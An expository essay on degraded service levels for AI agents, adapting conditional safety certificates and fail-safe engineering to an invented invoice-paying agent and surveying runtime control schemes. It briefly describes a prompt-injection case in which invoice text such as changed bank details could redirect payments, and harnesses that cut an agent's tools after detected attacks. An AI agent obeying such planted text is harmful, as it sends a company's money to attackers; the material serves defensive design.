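# Degraded service levels for AI agents whose safety conditions are not met

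## Agents assembled at run time and what a degraded level is

A degraded service level is a reduced set of actions that a system may take when a condition for its full service no longer holds. Engineers build such levels into cars, robots and industrial machinery. For machines that connect to one another in the field, some engineers also write conditional safety certificates, which name a service level for each set of conditions still met. AI agents raise the same problem in software because they can read mail, query databases and move money through tools and services run by other companies, any of which can change or become unavailable while the agent is working.

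### Tools in a loop

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition he settled on after gathering 211 from the public. OpenAI's press material, which Willison quotes, defines an agent more loosely as a system that can work independently on behalf of the user. OpenAI's definition describes what an agent is for, while Willison's describes how it is built, which matters more once a part fails.

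The loop centres on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot send an email or move money by itself. An ordinary program called the harness gives it a goal and a list of tools, and the model outputs a request to run one of those tools on particular inputs. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model produces its next request from the whole conversation. The cycle repeats until it meets a stopping condition, such as a finished task. Because the harness carries out every action, it can block any action the model requests.

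An agent's goal can come from another agent instead of a person. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment, and it allows an agent's user to be another agent. In its example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a second agent with specialised medical knowledge. The chatbot serves the person and is also the medical agent's user.

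The composition is the set of models, tools, services and other agents that work together on a task at a given moment. In conventional software, developers declare the libraries their program needs in advance and can check them before anyone runs it. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, contrast this with agents, which acquire documents, outside interfaces and tools while they work. The model often chooses among them by matching the task against the tools' descriptions, so nobody can easily list in advance what a given run will depend on.

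The Model Context Protocol (2026) is a common open standard for connecting an agent to its tools. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. In the version of 28 July 2026, a client (the agent's side of the connection) can request a server's list of tools and keep it for a period stated in the response. There is no lasting session between the two sides, so each request may go to any of the machines that run the server. According to the protocol's developer documentation, a client is notified of changes to the tool list only through a stream it has opened. Without that stream, an agent may keep using an old list until it expires. Even a fresh list is weak evidence of what the tools do, because a tool's owner can replace its code without changing its name or description.

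### An invented example: the invoice agent

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email. It sends each payee's name to a third-party screening service, which compares the name with lists of sanctioned persons and known fraudsters. It asks an outside agent, run by another firm, to look up the supplier's details. Then it pays through a bank tool. The composition therefore includes a language model, a mail reader, the screening service, the outside agent, the bank tool, and any other tools and models the outside agent uses, which the company cannot see.

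A safety condition is a statement about the composition or its surroundings that must be true before the system may operate at a given service level. The company lets the agent pay invoices on five such conditions:

1. The screening service answers, and it runs a version that the company has approved.
2. The bank tool has not changed since the company approved it.
3. The company has verified the outside agent's identity.
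4. No unchecked text from outside can influence the payment.
5. A human approver is on duty.

Security researchers have arrived at similar requirements. Jiang and colleagues say that secure tool use depends on four properties. The tool's identifier must lead to the intended implementation, the code that loads must match the authenticated tool, the tool must fit what the user wants, and it must run with no more authority than the job needs. They argue that violating any one of these is enough to cause harm outside the system. The conditions on the screening service, the bank tool and the outside agent's identity all concern whether a part is what the company thinks it is.

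The condition on outside text needs explaining because the agent has to read invoices, which are themselves outside text. A language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so if an invoice contains the sentence "our bank details have changed, please use the account below", the model may treat it as an instruction. Jiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this just by leaving text where the agent will retrieve it, without breaking into the company's computers or tampering with the model. For the invoice agent, the condition means that an amount or account number reaches the bank tool only after a check against something the company trusts, such as its own purchase order, and that no free text from the email reaches the payment step.

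One condition for full service, the presence of an approver, depends on the agent's surroundings. When the approver goes home at six, that condition fails, even though the code is unchanged and every tool still works.

### Why the earlier judgement becomes conditional

Engineers normally collect the evidence for a system's safety before anyone uses it, through testing, verification and certification. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) argues that some of this work has to move to run time when a system modifies itself in operation, since the required properties must hold before, during and after each change. *Runtime Safety Assurance for Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Amorim, Ratasich and colleagues, 2018) describes the difficulty of assuring the safety of machines that combine with one another in the field. Current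 practice under the safety standards assumes that engineers understand the entire system and all its contexts at design time. They cannot do this for such machines, because different firms develop the parts and mostly do not know what else their part will work with. The invoice agent is in the same position. The company can test it thoroughly in March, but only with the screening service and the bank tool as they are then.

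The company can still establish an if-then statement beforehand. Cheng and colleagues call this form "assume/guarantee", which means that if certain assumptions hold, the result has certain required properties. For the invoice agent, the statement might be that if all five conditions hold, money goes only to screened payees and only in amounts that the company owes. If a condition fails, the company's reason for believing the agent safe no longer applies, although the agent has not necessarily become dangerous, since an altered bank tool, for example, may be an improved one. The if-then statement does not specify what the agent may do after a condition fails.

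Five conditions, each true or false, allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Thirty conditions would allow more than a billion, far too many to test one by one. Cheng and colleagues see an opportunity for checks at run time, because many quantities that are undetermined during development have definite values once the system is running, which leaves fewer states to examine. At any moment the invoice agent is in exactly one of its 32 combinations, and the company only needs to know what the agent may do in that one.

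A service level is a defined set of things the system may do when specific safety conditions are met. A degraded level is any level below full service that the system enters because a safety condition is not met. At a degraded level, the invoice agent might lose the bank tool but keep its other tools.

A developer can lower an agent's level by taking tools away, or by leaving them in place and requiring the agent to ask for feedback more often. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes an agent's agency, which depends partly on the tools it can use, from its autonomy, the extent to which it is designed to work without its user. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has little agency but much autonomy. Another may have many tools but stop to ask for feedback before using them.

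### Two meanings of graceful degradation

Engineers call an orderly loss of service "graceful degradation", but the term has two meanings, and they pull in opposite directions.

In fault tolerance, the branch of computing concerned with programs that keep working when parts of them fail, service continues under a weaker specification. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, gave this idea an exact form. They describe a program by a lattice, here an ordered family of specifications, with one specification for each set of constraints that the program might be able to satisfy. While it can satisfy the strongest set, it meets its preferred specification. If a crashed site or a divided network forces it down to a weaker set, the specification loosens and permits additional behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". Take a queue that ought to hand out its oldest item. If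 another process has locked that item, the program may hand out the oldest unlocked one, so that the order suffers a little and the work goes on. Write B(C) for the behaviours that the specification permits under a set of constraints C. Then

if C ⊆ D, then B(D) ⊆ B(C).

With fewer constraints in force, the program may do more.

Later work in this tradition addresses cases that ordinary fault tolerance does not cover. *Graceful degradation via versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) specifies what behaviour would still be meaningful when a system suffers more failures than its designers assumed. *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* (Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka, 2019) deals with programs that may be unable to return to their original specification after a fault.

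Safety engineers use the term for the opposite arrangement, in which a system keeps its safety guarantee but provides less service. A consultancy's guide, Risknowlogy's *Graceful Degradation* (2025), describes a predefined mode in which a system pauses or simplifies non-critical features so that alarms and shutdown functions remain dependable. Pilz's *Fault tolerance in machine safety*, a manufacturer's white paper, uses "degraded operation" for a machine that continues to perform a safety function after a fault, without reducing workers' safety. Houtermans's *Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety* (2026), which discusses IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses the term somewhat differently, for a loss of redundancy in which one of several parallel channels fails but the remaining ones still reduce the risk to an acceptable level. All three are trade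 publications, which are good evidence of how practitioners use the term but provide no evidence of how well such modes perform.

The difference shows when the invoice agent's screening service goes down. Under the fault-tolerance meaning the agent might continue to pay on the strength of last week's screening results, and the company would put up with the occasional bad payment. Under the safety meaning the agent pays nobody it cannot screen, though it may still read invoices and prepare payments for later. "Degraded level" has the safety meaning here. Write A(K) for the actions open to the agent while the set of conditions K holds. Then

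if K ⊆ L, then A(K) ⊆ A(L).

Losing a condition can remove actions but never add any, which is the reverse of the order in Herlihy and Wing's lattice.

Which of the two meanings applies depends on what the company has promised. If it had guaranteed that every payee passed a screening within the past seven days, last week's results would satisfy the guarantee, and paying on the basis of them would not weaken it. The safety meaning therefore constrains the company only if someone writes the guarantee down before the failure. Otherwise the company can always claim afterwards that it had a weaker guarantee in mind.

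### Safe states, and why stopping is not always enough

When a fault occurs, a fail-safe system stops performing its function and enters a safe state, in which it can remain without causing unacceptable harm. A fail-operational system keeps a reduced function running. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that automotive engineers use these terms inconsistently or without defining them, and proposed classifying systems by whether they are in a safe state, whether they still provide their function, and how well they provide it.

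| Term in Stolte and colleagues' scheme | Safe state | Function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | yes | continues | at least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | yes | continues | below nominal |
| Fail-safe | yes | ceases | none |
| Fail-unsafe | no | may or may not continue | irrelevant |

Stolte and colleagues define "fail-operational" more strictly than is common, because they require full performance. The computer scientist Kopetz, whom they quote, applies the word to systems that maintain minimal service after a failure, and Amorim and colleagues also use it for limited operation. The broader sense applies here. It includes the "limp home" mode of a car engine, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed. Stolte and colleagues classify that mode as fail-degraded.

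The same event can be fail-safe for one component and leave the whole system degraded. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with an electronic steering system in which two motors push on the same rack. When motor A develops a fault, it stops exerting torque, which is fail-safe for that motor. If motor B can supply all the torque the car requires, the steering keeps its nominal performance. If motor B can supply only part of it, the steering performs below nominal, which counts as fail-degraded only while the remaining performance is enough to drive safely. Similarly, a company that switches off the bank tool has made one part of the invoice agent fail-safe, while the agent as a whole continues at a lower level.

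Stolte and colleagues apply each of these labels to a particular combination of faults. An agent might cope well with losing its screening service, but badly if no approver is on duty at the time. A claim about the entire system fails if the designers have left even one combination uncovered.

A stop by itself is not a safe state either. A driverless car that cannot finish its trip performs a manoeuvre that ends in what the standards call a minimal risk condition. Under one of the technical reports that Stolte and colleagues discuss, this condition may still be too risky to count as safe. A car stopped in a traffic lane is an example. Kopetz adds that the safe state is a property of the controlled object, not of the computer that controls it. For the invoice agent, the controlled object is the company's money, so a payment may already be on its way when the program halts. The kind of harm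 also differs. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, counts only injury to people and damage to their health, whereas the invoice agent's main risk is financial loss, which Amorim and colleagues include among the risks of such systems.

Some systems need to be fail-operational because they have no safe state they can easily reach. A driverless car at speed has no driver to take over, as Amorim and colleagues note, so it has to detect the failure, avoid the hazard and keep some function going without interruption. Even pulling over requires steering and brakes. The invoice agent can usually stop between two invoices and do no damage for an afternoon. After some weeks, though, suppliers charge late fees or hold back deliveries, so the stopped state is safe only for a limited time. For office agents of this kind, the main reason for reduced levels is the work lost by stopping,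 much more than any danger in the stop itself.

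## How conditional safety certificates choose a service level

The invoice agent's five conditions allow 32 combinations, and the company has to decide what the agent may still do in each one. For connected machines, experts can record such decisions at design time in a conditional safety certificate, or ConSert. A ConSert lists several safety properties that a component can guarantee to other components, and the conditions under which each guarantee holds. While the machine runs, a small program checks the conditions and determines which guarantees hold.

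### Moving part of certification to run time

Certification is a judgement that deploying a particular system in a particular context poses no unacceptable risk. According to Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, it rests on claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. An assurance case is a document that sets out all three. Rushby suggested writing the argument as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

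The symbol ⊢ means "proves". If the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the design S satisfies the requirement R. Once engineers have written the assumptions down, a program can check some of them during operation. Programs that monitor other programs already existed in 2008, but Rushby's contribution was to take the monitored properties from the assurance case, so that the monitor checks the facts on which the safety argument depends. He meant this to supplement the work done before deployment.

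Some assumptions are impossible to check directly. In August 2005, the unit that supplied a Boeing 777's autopilot with air and motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart program assumed there would be at most one. The autopilot then responded to essentially random data, and the aircraft made a series of wild movements near Perth. Rushby points out that nobody could have monitored this assumption directly, because software cannot always detect which components are faulty. ConSerts have the same weakness, because they depend on facts that a sensor, a program or a person must be able to establish.

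However, a monitor often doesn't need a full diagnosis. For jet engines, Rushby lists only four responses to a fault: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down, or discharge its fire extinguisher. The diagnosis only has to be precise enough to pick one of them. Similarly, if a system has only a few service levels, the diagnosis only has to be precise enough to choose among those levels.

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, developed ConSerts in a series of papers up to 2013. Cheng and colleagues trace the core idea to Rushby. Schneider and Trapp gave each component its own certificate, which other components' certificates can refer to. Schneider's doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), treats the combined result as a certificate for the whole group of machines, which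 the group can use to decide automatically whether it is safe to run.

Farm machinery shows why separate certificates are useful. Some balers, which roll cut hay or straw into bales, can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls them. The tractor and the baler often come from different manufacturers. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues report in *WAP* (2021, first published in 2015) that such control worked only for fixed pairs of machines that the manufacturers had analysed together. With ConSerts, the baler's manufacturer would instead state which safety properties the baler needs from any tractor.

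The same paper presents ConSerts as an "embryonic" form of the broader digital dependability identity (DDI), a machine-readable model of a component's dependability. The component's maker creates the DDI during design, issues it with the component and keeps it up to date throughout the component's life. The DDI holds claims, the evidence for them, and the component's requirements on other systems. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) separates a design-time DDI, which contains the full assurance case, from a runtime DDI, which has ConSerts at its core and contains only what the machine needs for decisions in operation. SESAME, a later European project, produced executable DDIs for teams of robots, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

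### Guarantees, demands and runtime evidence

A ConSert's guarantees depend on two kinds of condition. A demand is a safety property that the component needs another component to guarantee. Runtime evidence is a fact checked on the component's own side during operation. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the introduction to an online handbook on ConSerts, this evidence can come from a sensor or a person, such as a safety engineer who confirms that an installation is correct.

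Each guarantee has a logic tree that joins its demands and evidence with AND and OR. One of the handbook's examples, slightly reworded, is:

far area free of people = (far zone unoccupied OR approach speed ≤ 2 m/s) AND installation approved

If the scanner detects something in the far zone, the guarantee still holds as long as the object approaches slowly enough. The guarantee also requires the engineer's approval, whatever the sensors read.

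The trees contain no NOT, which has a useful consequence. Suppose that e and e′ are two states of the evidence and demands, and that everything true in e is also true in e′. Then, for any guarantee g,

if g(e) is true, then g(e′) is true.

Losing a fact can therefore remove a guarantee but never add one. Degraded levels also require the permitted actions to follow the same ordering, which happens only if the engineers make sure that each lower level permits nothing that the levels above it forbid.

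Reich and colleagues show several levels at work in a platoon of two trucks. A person drives the leading truck, and the following truck controls its own speed so that it can stay close behind and save fuel. The follower has to keep at least the distance

d = v_F ρ + ½ a_F ρ² + (v_F + ρ a_F)² / (2 b_F) − v_L² / (2 b_L),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, a_F is its greatest acceleration, b_F is the weakest braking assumed for the follower, and b_L is the strongest braking assumed for the leader. The last term is the leader's braking distance. If the leader reports too high a speed, the follower overestimates this distance and drives too close.

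The follower's certificate therefore has a level for each size of possible error:

| Level | Follower's guarantee | Largest excess in the leader's reported speed | Evidence needed in the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe platooning at a small gap | 2 km/h | Wheel-speed measurement and engine-based estimate both healthy |
| 2 | Safe platooning at a larger gap | 4 km/h | Engine-based estimate healthy |
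| 3 | No platooning | no limit | none |

Levels 1 and 2 also require a communication delay below 300 ms and a healthy speed measurement in the follower. When the leader's wheel-speed measurement fails, the platoon drops to level 2 and stays together. Speed errors add little to the safe distance. For example, at 80 km/h, with the leader's braking limited to 9.81 m/s², an error of 2 km/h adds about 1.2 m and an error of 4 km/h about 2.5 m.

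### Matching components before they start

Software uses the ConSerts in two steps, which Fraunhofer IESE calls composition time and evaluation time. At composition time, when components first join or someone rearranges them, the software determines whether they could work together safely in principle.

The software builds a graph in which each component is a node and an arrow runs from the component that provides a guarantee to the component that demands it. It first adds the components that have no demands. It then adds each other component only if guarantees already in the graph match all its demands. The graph has no cycles, so a guarantee cannot depend on itself through a chain of other components.

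A guarantee matches a demand only if both belong to the same type of service, describe the same quantity, and have compatible values. The direction of the comparison depends on the quantity. If the quantity must reach at least a certain value, then D ⊆ G, where G is the range of values in the guarantee and D is the range in the demand. For example, a robot that needs 0.3 seconds of warning can use a scanner that provides 0.4 seconds, because the range from 0 to 0.3 lies inside the range from 0 to 0.4. If the quantity must stay below a limit, then G ⊆ D. For example, a truck that tolerates a speed error of 4 km/h can follow one whose error is at most 2 km/h.

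The user of Fraunhofer IESE's tool chooses the order in which to add components to the graph. The tool may therefore reject a suitable component only because the one that would meet its demand has not been added yet. This mistake causes delay but does not endanger anyone, since the tool errs towards rejecting components.

### Recomputing the guarantees during operation

At evaluation time, each component runs a monitor that repeats a short cycle. The monitor collects its own runtime evidence and the guarantees sent by other components. For each piece of evidence, it uses the majority value of the most recent readings. It then recomputes each guarantee from its logic tree and sends the results to the components that depend on them. The calculation starts with components that have no demands on other components and ends with the application that the user started.

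In Fraunhofer IESE's performance test, the window holds three readings. One stray reading therefore changes nothing, but a real change takes effect only after it appears in two readings. If the monitor has no value for a measurement, the code treats the evidence as false. Because the trees have no NOT operators, this can only remove guarantees. A broken cable or a sensor that stops reporting lowers the service level, but a sensor that reports a plausible wrong value can leave it too high.

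Schneider and colleagues number the guarantees for a service from 1, the best, to n, the worst. The component runs at the highest level whose guarantee is currently true:

current level = the smallest i for which gᵢ is true

In the baler example, the last guarantee is a default that the baler can always give. It permits only very constrained operation, for instance without automated steering. The rule can therefore always select a guarantee, but the default still needs its own safety argument.

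### A robot arm and a laser scanner

Fraunhofer IESE's main worked example is a robot arm that picks material out of bins on a workbench while a person brings and removes boxes. A laser scanner monitors the area around the bench. The robot has to stop before the person can reach it, and a faster arm takes longer to stop. Each speed mode therefore requires the area to stay free of people for a certain time that covers the arm's electrical response and braking.

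The scanner's guarantee is the amount of time it can provide. It depends on the size S of the zone that the scanner has found empty, since a person outside the zone must cross it to reach the robot. The formulas follow ISO 13855, a standard on the placement of safeguards, and assume that the person approaches at 1,600 mm/s. The scanner first uses up part of the zone itself:

t₀ = (scan time + interference protection) × number of scans + processing time

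S_LS = 1,600 mm/s × t₀ + tolerance + reflection surcharge + reach surcharge

The reach surcharge allows for a person who reaches towards the robot without the scanner detecting it. It equals 1,200 mm − 0.4 × the scanner's height. The remaining distance gives the guaranteed time:

t = (S − S_LS) / 1,600 mm/s

The calculation below combines Fraunhofer IESE's example values with illustrative ones. In a real installation, the scanner's manual and the workplace layout would provide actual values in place of the illustrative ones.

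| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Scan time | 30 ms | Fraunhofer IESE's example |
| Interference protection | 0 ms | Fraunhofer IESE's example range, 0 to 3 ms |
| Number of scans | 2 | Fraunhofer IESE's example range, 2 to 16 |
| Processing time | 35 ms | Fraunhofer IESE's example |
| Tolerance | 100 mm | illustrative |
| Reflection surcharge | 0 mm | illustrative |
| Scanner height | 300 mm | illustrative |
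| Zone size | 2,000 mm | illustrative |
| Time needed at full speed | 0.6 s | illustrative |
| Time needed at reduced speed | 0.3 s | illustrative |

The response time is (30 + 0) × 2 + 35 = 95 ms, during which a person covers 152 mm. The reach surcharge is 1,200 − 0.4 × 300 = 1,080 mm. Adding the tolerance gives S_LS = 152 + 100 + 0 + 1,080 = 1,332 mm. A person crosses the remaining 668 mm of the 2,000 mm zone in about 0.42 s. The monitor therefore blocks full speed, which needs 0.6 s, but allows reduced speed, which needs 0.3 s.

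If the scanner's certificate listed only the 2,000 mm zone, the full-speed demand would have no match during composition. Under a literal reading of the rule, the software would then reject the whole robot, including its reduced-speed mode. The engineers can avoid this by adding a 2,400 mm zone to the certificate. That zone leaves 1,068 mm, or 0.67 s, which is enough for full speed. Both demands then match, and the mode is chosen at evaluation time. The robot runs at full speed when nobody is within 2,400 mm and slows down when someone is between 2,000 and 2,400 mm away. If the person comes closer than 2,000 mm, the robot loses the reduced-speed guarantee too.

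The guarantee depends on the scanner's settings and on delays elsewhere. If the scanner evaluates 16 scans instead of 2, its response time rises to 515 ms and it uses up 2,004 mm, so the 2,000 mm zone guarantees nothing. Fraunhofer IESE places a workspace certificate between the scanner and the robot, and that certificate subtracts the time that messages spend on the network. In the illustrative case, about 0.12 s of delay would use up the margin for reduced speed. The majority filter alone can exceed that, since a window of three readings can take up to 0.2 s to register a person's arrival at ten readings a second, the rate in one of the handbook's code examples. The engineers would have to take readings more often or enlarge the zone.

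### What the experts decide in advance

Safety engineers judge what is dangerous at design time, so the machine doing this arithmetic does not have to. They start by analysing the hazards and building an assurance case for each component. They specify a demand where the argument relies on another system, and runtime evidence where it relies on a fact that can only be known during operation. They then define every level and its conditions. Schneider and colleagues want safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies to issue the certificate after a strict manual check, as they would an ordinary one.

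Once Fraunhofer IESE's tool has turned a ConSert into code, the ConSert's structure is fixed, and the program only selects among the service levels it defines. The code has about 150 fixed lines plus about 10 for each element of the certificate, which is short enough for a person to review.

The engineers also choose which quantities to monitor. They have to assume the worst case for anything left unmonitored, which is simpler to defend but reduces performance all the time. For the baler, unexpected acceleration from a standstill is most dangerous near housing, where bystanders are more often present. In Schneider and colleagues' example, operation there requires level d on the agricultural safety scale, while level c is enough elsewhere. A baler without location data would have to meet level d everywhere. With a satellite position and a suitable map, it could run all its automatic functions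 on remote fields with only a level c guarantee.

The location check then becomes part of the safety system, because an error in the map could wrongly switch on functions beside a playground. Reich and colleagues require engineers to develop a runtime monitor as rigorously as the hazard it controls demands. Monitoring regains performance but requires additional safety engineering, so it is worthwhile only where conditions vary enough.

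Companies also need a shared vocabulary before their certificates can match. Fraunhofer IESE expects standards organisations or similar bodies to define the service types and quantities for each industry. Makers of tractors and balers can agree on the limited number of ways their machines interact. An AI agent's tools vary far more, and evidence about a language model's behaviour rarely reduces to true or false. If the experts overlooked a hazard, the certificate has no condition for it, so the monitor may keep a guarantee in force while the hazard is present.

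### Use beyond research demonstrators

Published evidence for ConSerts comes mostly from demonstrations by the people who developed them. Schneider's 2014 thesis reported that its validation showed the approach was feasible but had limitations. In 2015, Schneider and colleagues wrote that the certificates still lacked the required maturity. The truck platoon study, an industrial case study with authors from the vehicle-engineering company AVL, demonstrates how to derive the certificates from a safety analysis. It does not report accident rates or time spent at each service level on the road.

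The tools have since improved. Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos built a generator that turns ConSerts into monitoring programs and tried it on a robot-assisted manufacturing task. Fraunhofer IESE ran a generated monitor on a 64 MHz microcontroller with speed and memory comparable to those of chips in safety-critical products. This suggests that cheap hardware can do the calculation, though other parts of the problem are harder.

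The 2022 handbook warns readers not to treat the robot's risk analysis as complete or correct. Its example application uses a version of the Robot Operating System (a common software framework) that is unsuitable for safety-critical work. Engineers could not yet validate the compiler that produces the final program, and the integration of ConSerts with DDIs was unfinished. Hillen, Huck and Laxman, who applied ConSerts to people and robots working together, also judged that safety assurance was not yet ready for factories that rearrange their machines on demand.

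Fraunhofer IESE offers the method commercially. On its service page, *ConSerts*, it advertises design tools, runtime libraries and protocols to manufacturers, but it names no product that uses them. Companies may have adopted ConSerts without publishing the results. Public evidence supports the claim that engineers can write such certificates and that small computers can evaluate them, but it includes no measurements of how often a certified machine in daily use picks the wrong level.

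## Service levels for an AI agent

A company can write its invoice agent's service levels as a ConSert, so that the agent runs at the highest level whose conditions hold. The levels restrict the agent only if software outside the language model enforces them. This software allows or blocks actions at the enforcement point, which for the invoice agent is a gateway that every tool call passes through.

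### A decision table for the invoice agent

The table below is an invented example with five levels.

| Level | Permitted actions | Conditions it needs | Failure that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full service | Read invoices, screen payees, consult the outside agent, draft payments, pay | All conditions | none |
| 2. No delegation | As level 1, but without the outside agent, and only for suppliers already in the company's records | Gateway, bank tool, approver, screening, outside text | The company cannot verify the outside agent's identity |
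| 3. Every payment confirmed | As level 2, but each payment waits until the approver has checked and confirmed it | Gateway, bank tool, approver | Screening is down or has changed, or unchecked text could influence a payment |
| 4. Read and draft only | Read invoices and save draft payments for later | Gateway | The bank tool has changed, or no approver is on duty |
| 5. Stop and hand over | None; employees take over the open invoices | none | The gateway fails |

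Write S for the condition on the screening service, B for the bank tool, I for the outside agent's identity, T for outside text and H for the human approver. The sixth condition, G, is that the gateway works, because without it the company cannot hold the agent to any level. With ∧ for "and", the conditions are

g₁ = G ∧ B ∧ H ∧ S ∧ T ∧ I

g₂ = G ∧ B ∧ H ∧ S ∧ T

g₃ = G ∧ B ∧ H

g₄ = G

g₅ = true

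Each level requires only some of the conditions of the level above it, so an agent that qualifies for one level also qualifies for every lower one. Lower levels permit fewer actions.

While the gateway works, the other five conditions can combine in 32 ways. One combination gives full service, one gives level 2, six give level 3 and 24 give level 4. These counts don't show how long the agent spends at each level, because some failures are much more common than others. For example, the approver goes home every evening, and the agent then drops from full service to drafting. If the company wants the agent to make payments at night, it has to add a level, such as one that allows small recurring payments to suppliers it has screened that day, and argue separately that this level is safe.

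Only a failure of the gateway leads to level 5. Engineers call a control "fail-closed" if it blocks everything when it breaks, and "fail-open" if it lets everything through. In *Governed MCP* (2026), a gateway for agent tools denies a call when the model that checks it is unavailable. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) also chooses fail-closed for robots, but warns that halting can itself cause failures in time-critical work. In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), if a safety check times out, the software blocks high-risk actions but may log low-risk ones and let them proceed. Repeated time-outs put the system into a degraded mode. An invoice can usually wait an hour, so the company loses little by failing closed.

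### Two failures at once

Suppose the screening service goes down at seven in the evening, an hour after the approver has left. If the company had written a separate response for each failure, the response to "screening down" would be "confirm every payment", but nobody would be there to confirm them. Payments would pile up, and a badly designed program might release them when a time limit ran out.

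The decision table avoids this because it tests the conditions of each level. The loss of S rules out levels 1 and 2, and the loss of H rules out level 3. The agent therefore drops to level 4 and drafts payments overnight. Each draft has to record that nobody has screened the payee, or the approver may assume the next morning that someone has.

Any level that relies on a substitute needs a guarantee that the substitute can do the work. Level 3 needs this guarantee because it moves work from a program to a person. Knowing only that an approver is on duty is a weak guarantee. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an insurance case in which a junior underwriter approves a commitment that requires a senior underwriter's approval, so the approval is invalid even though the tool permission is valid. An approval can also become invalid if someone changes the case before the agent acts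 on it. For the invoice agent, H should therefore mean that someone with authority over the amount is available.

That person also needs time. An approver with 400 payments waiting cannot check them properly, even when on duty. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) treats people's availability, expertise, workload and response time as resources that a system has to schedule.

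Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, build this dependence into their definition of autonomy. Each of their tiers, T0 to T4, specifies who takes over when the agent cannot continue. At T2 a person approves every material action. At T3 the agent does the whole task and hands over to a person when it needs help. At T4 the system must put itself into a tested safe state, as far as possible, and a person learns of it afterwards. If the logs of a T2 agent show that people approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify it as T3, whatever its settings require. By the same reasoning, level 3 offers less protection than the table indicates if the approver accepts every payment without checking it.

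### Levels that depend on conditions or detected attacks

Published schemes for agents differ mainly in what causes a change of level. Sharma and Shah's scheme is the closest to the invoice table. They propose "degraded profiles", such as fixed local rules when a remote model is unavailable, fewer capabilities during an incident, and human review when confidence drops. The software has to record the degraded mode so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation. They also require that a component not treat losing contact with its control service as permission to proceed. Their paper is a design proposal without a large-scale test, and it leaves the details of each profile to the operator's policy.

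Other schemes respond to signs of an attack. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into five tiers of rising risk: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. The agent normally has access to all five. When a checking model classifies a tool call as unsafe or traces it to injected text, the harness disables the riskiest tier still available. After four such findings with no recovery in between, the agent has only read-only tools.

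Lin and colleagues tested their system on 200 benchmark tasks, with and without attacks. For a simple agent using DeepSeek-Chat, the system reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 51% to 29%, while task completion fell only from 95% to 94%. In a setup where a second agent reviewed the first one's actions, completion fell from 87% to 78%. The tools were simulated. Input filtering, checking, tool limits and rollback were all switched on together, so the comparison does not show how much the service levels contributed.

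The same five tiers appear in LoopHarness, a system that Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, designed for agents that work through many tasks without supervision. Attack evidence from one task lowers the highest permitted tier in later tasks. The system keeps a risk value Ξ and updates it after each round i:

Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γ Ξᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the strongest attack evidence in the current round, and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes old evidence fade. If the agent or its inputs break one of the system's fixed rules, γ becomes 1 and the evidence no longer fades.

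Wu and colleagues exclude an action's impact and the checking model's uncertainty from Ξ. These can send the current task to a more careful review but don't affect later tasks. If Ξ included them, a day of large but legitimate payments could move the invoice agent to a lower service level.

In 1,000 simulated attack episodes, LoopHarness let 0.1% of attacks succeed, compared with 88% to 98% for the alternatives. Each attack violated a rule that one of LoopHarness's components was built to check, so the result is good evidence that the components enforce their rules but much weaker evidence about how LoopHarness would handle other kinds of attack.

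A scheme that responds only to attacks would let the agent keep its bank tool during ordinary failures, such as when the screening service has an outage or the approver goes home. Conditions like those in the invoice table cover these cases, but not a gradual decline in the agent's accuracy. If the agent starts misreading amounts on a new invoice layout, all six conditions can remain true while it pays the wrong sums.

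### Levels that depend on a performance score

A score can reveal that kind of decline. In August 2026, AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* described a scheme from Amazon's cloud-computing business in which an agent earns its permissions through its record. Software computes a score from 0 to 100 over the agent's last 50 actions:

score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

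Consistency measures how predictably the agent uses its tools, and compliance covers its reasoning before it acts and its adherence to guardrails. The score places the agent in one of four tiers, and every new agent starts in the lowest.

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only, with two tools visible |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Write operations too; a person approves high-risk ones |
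| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

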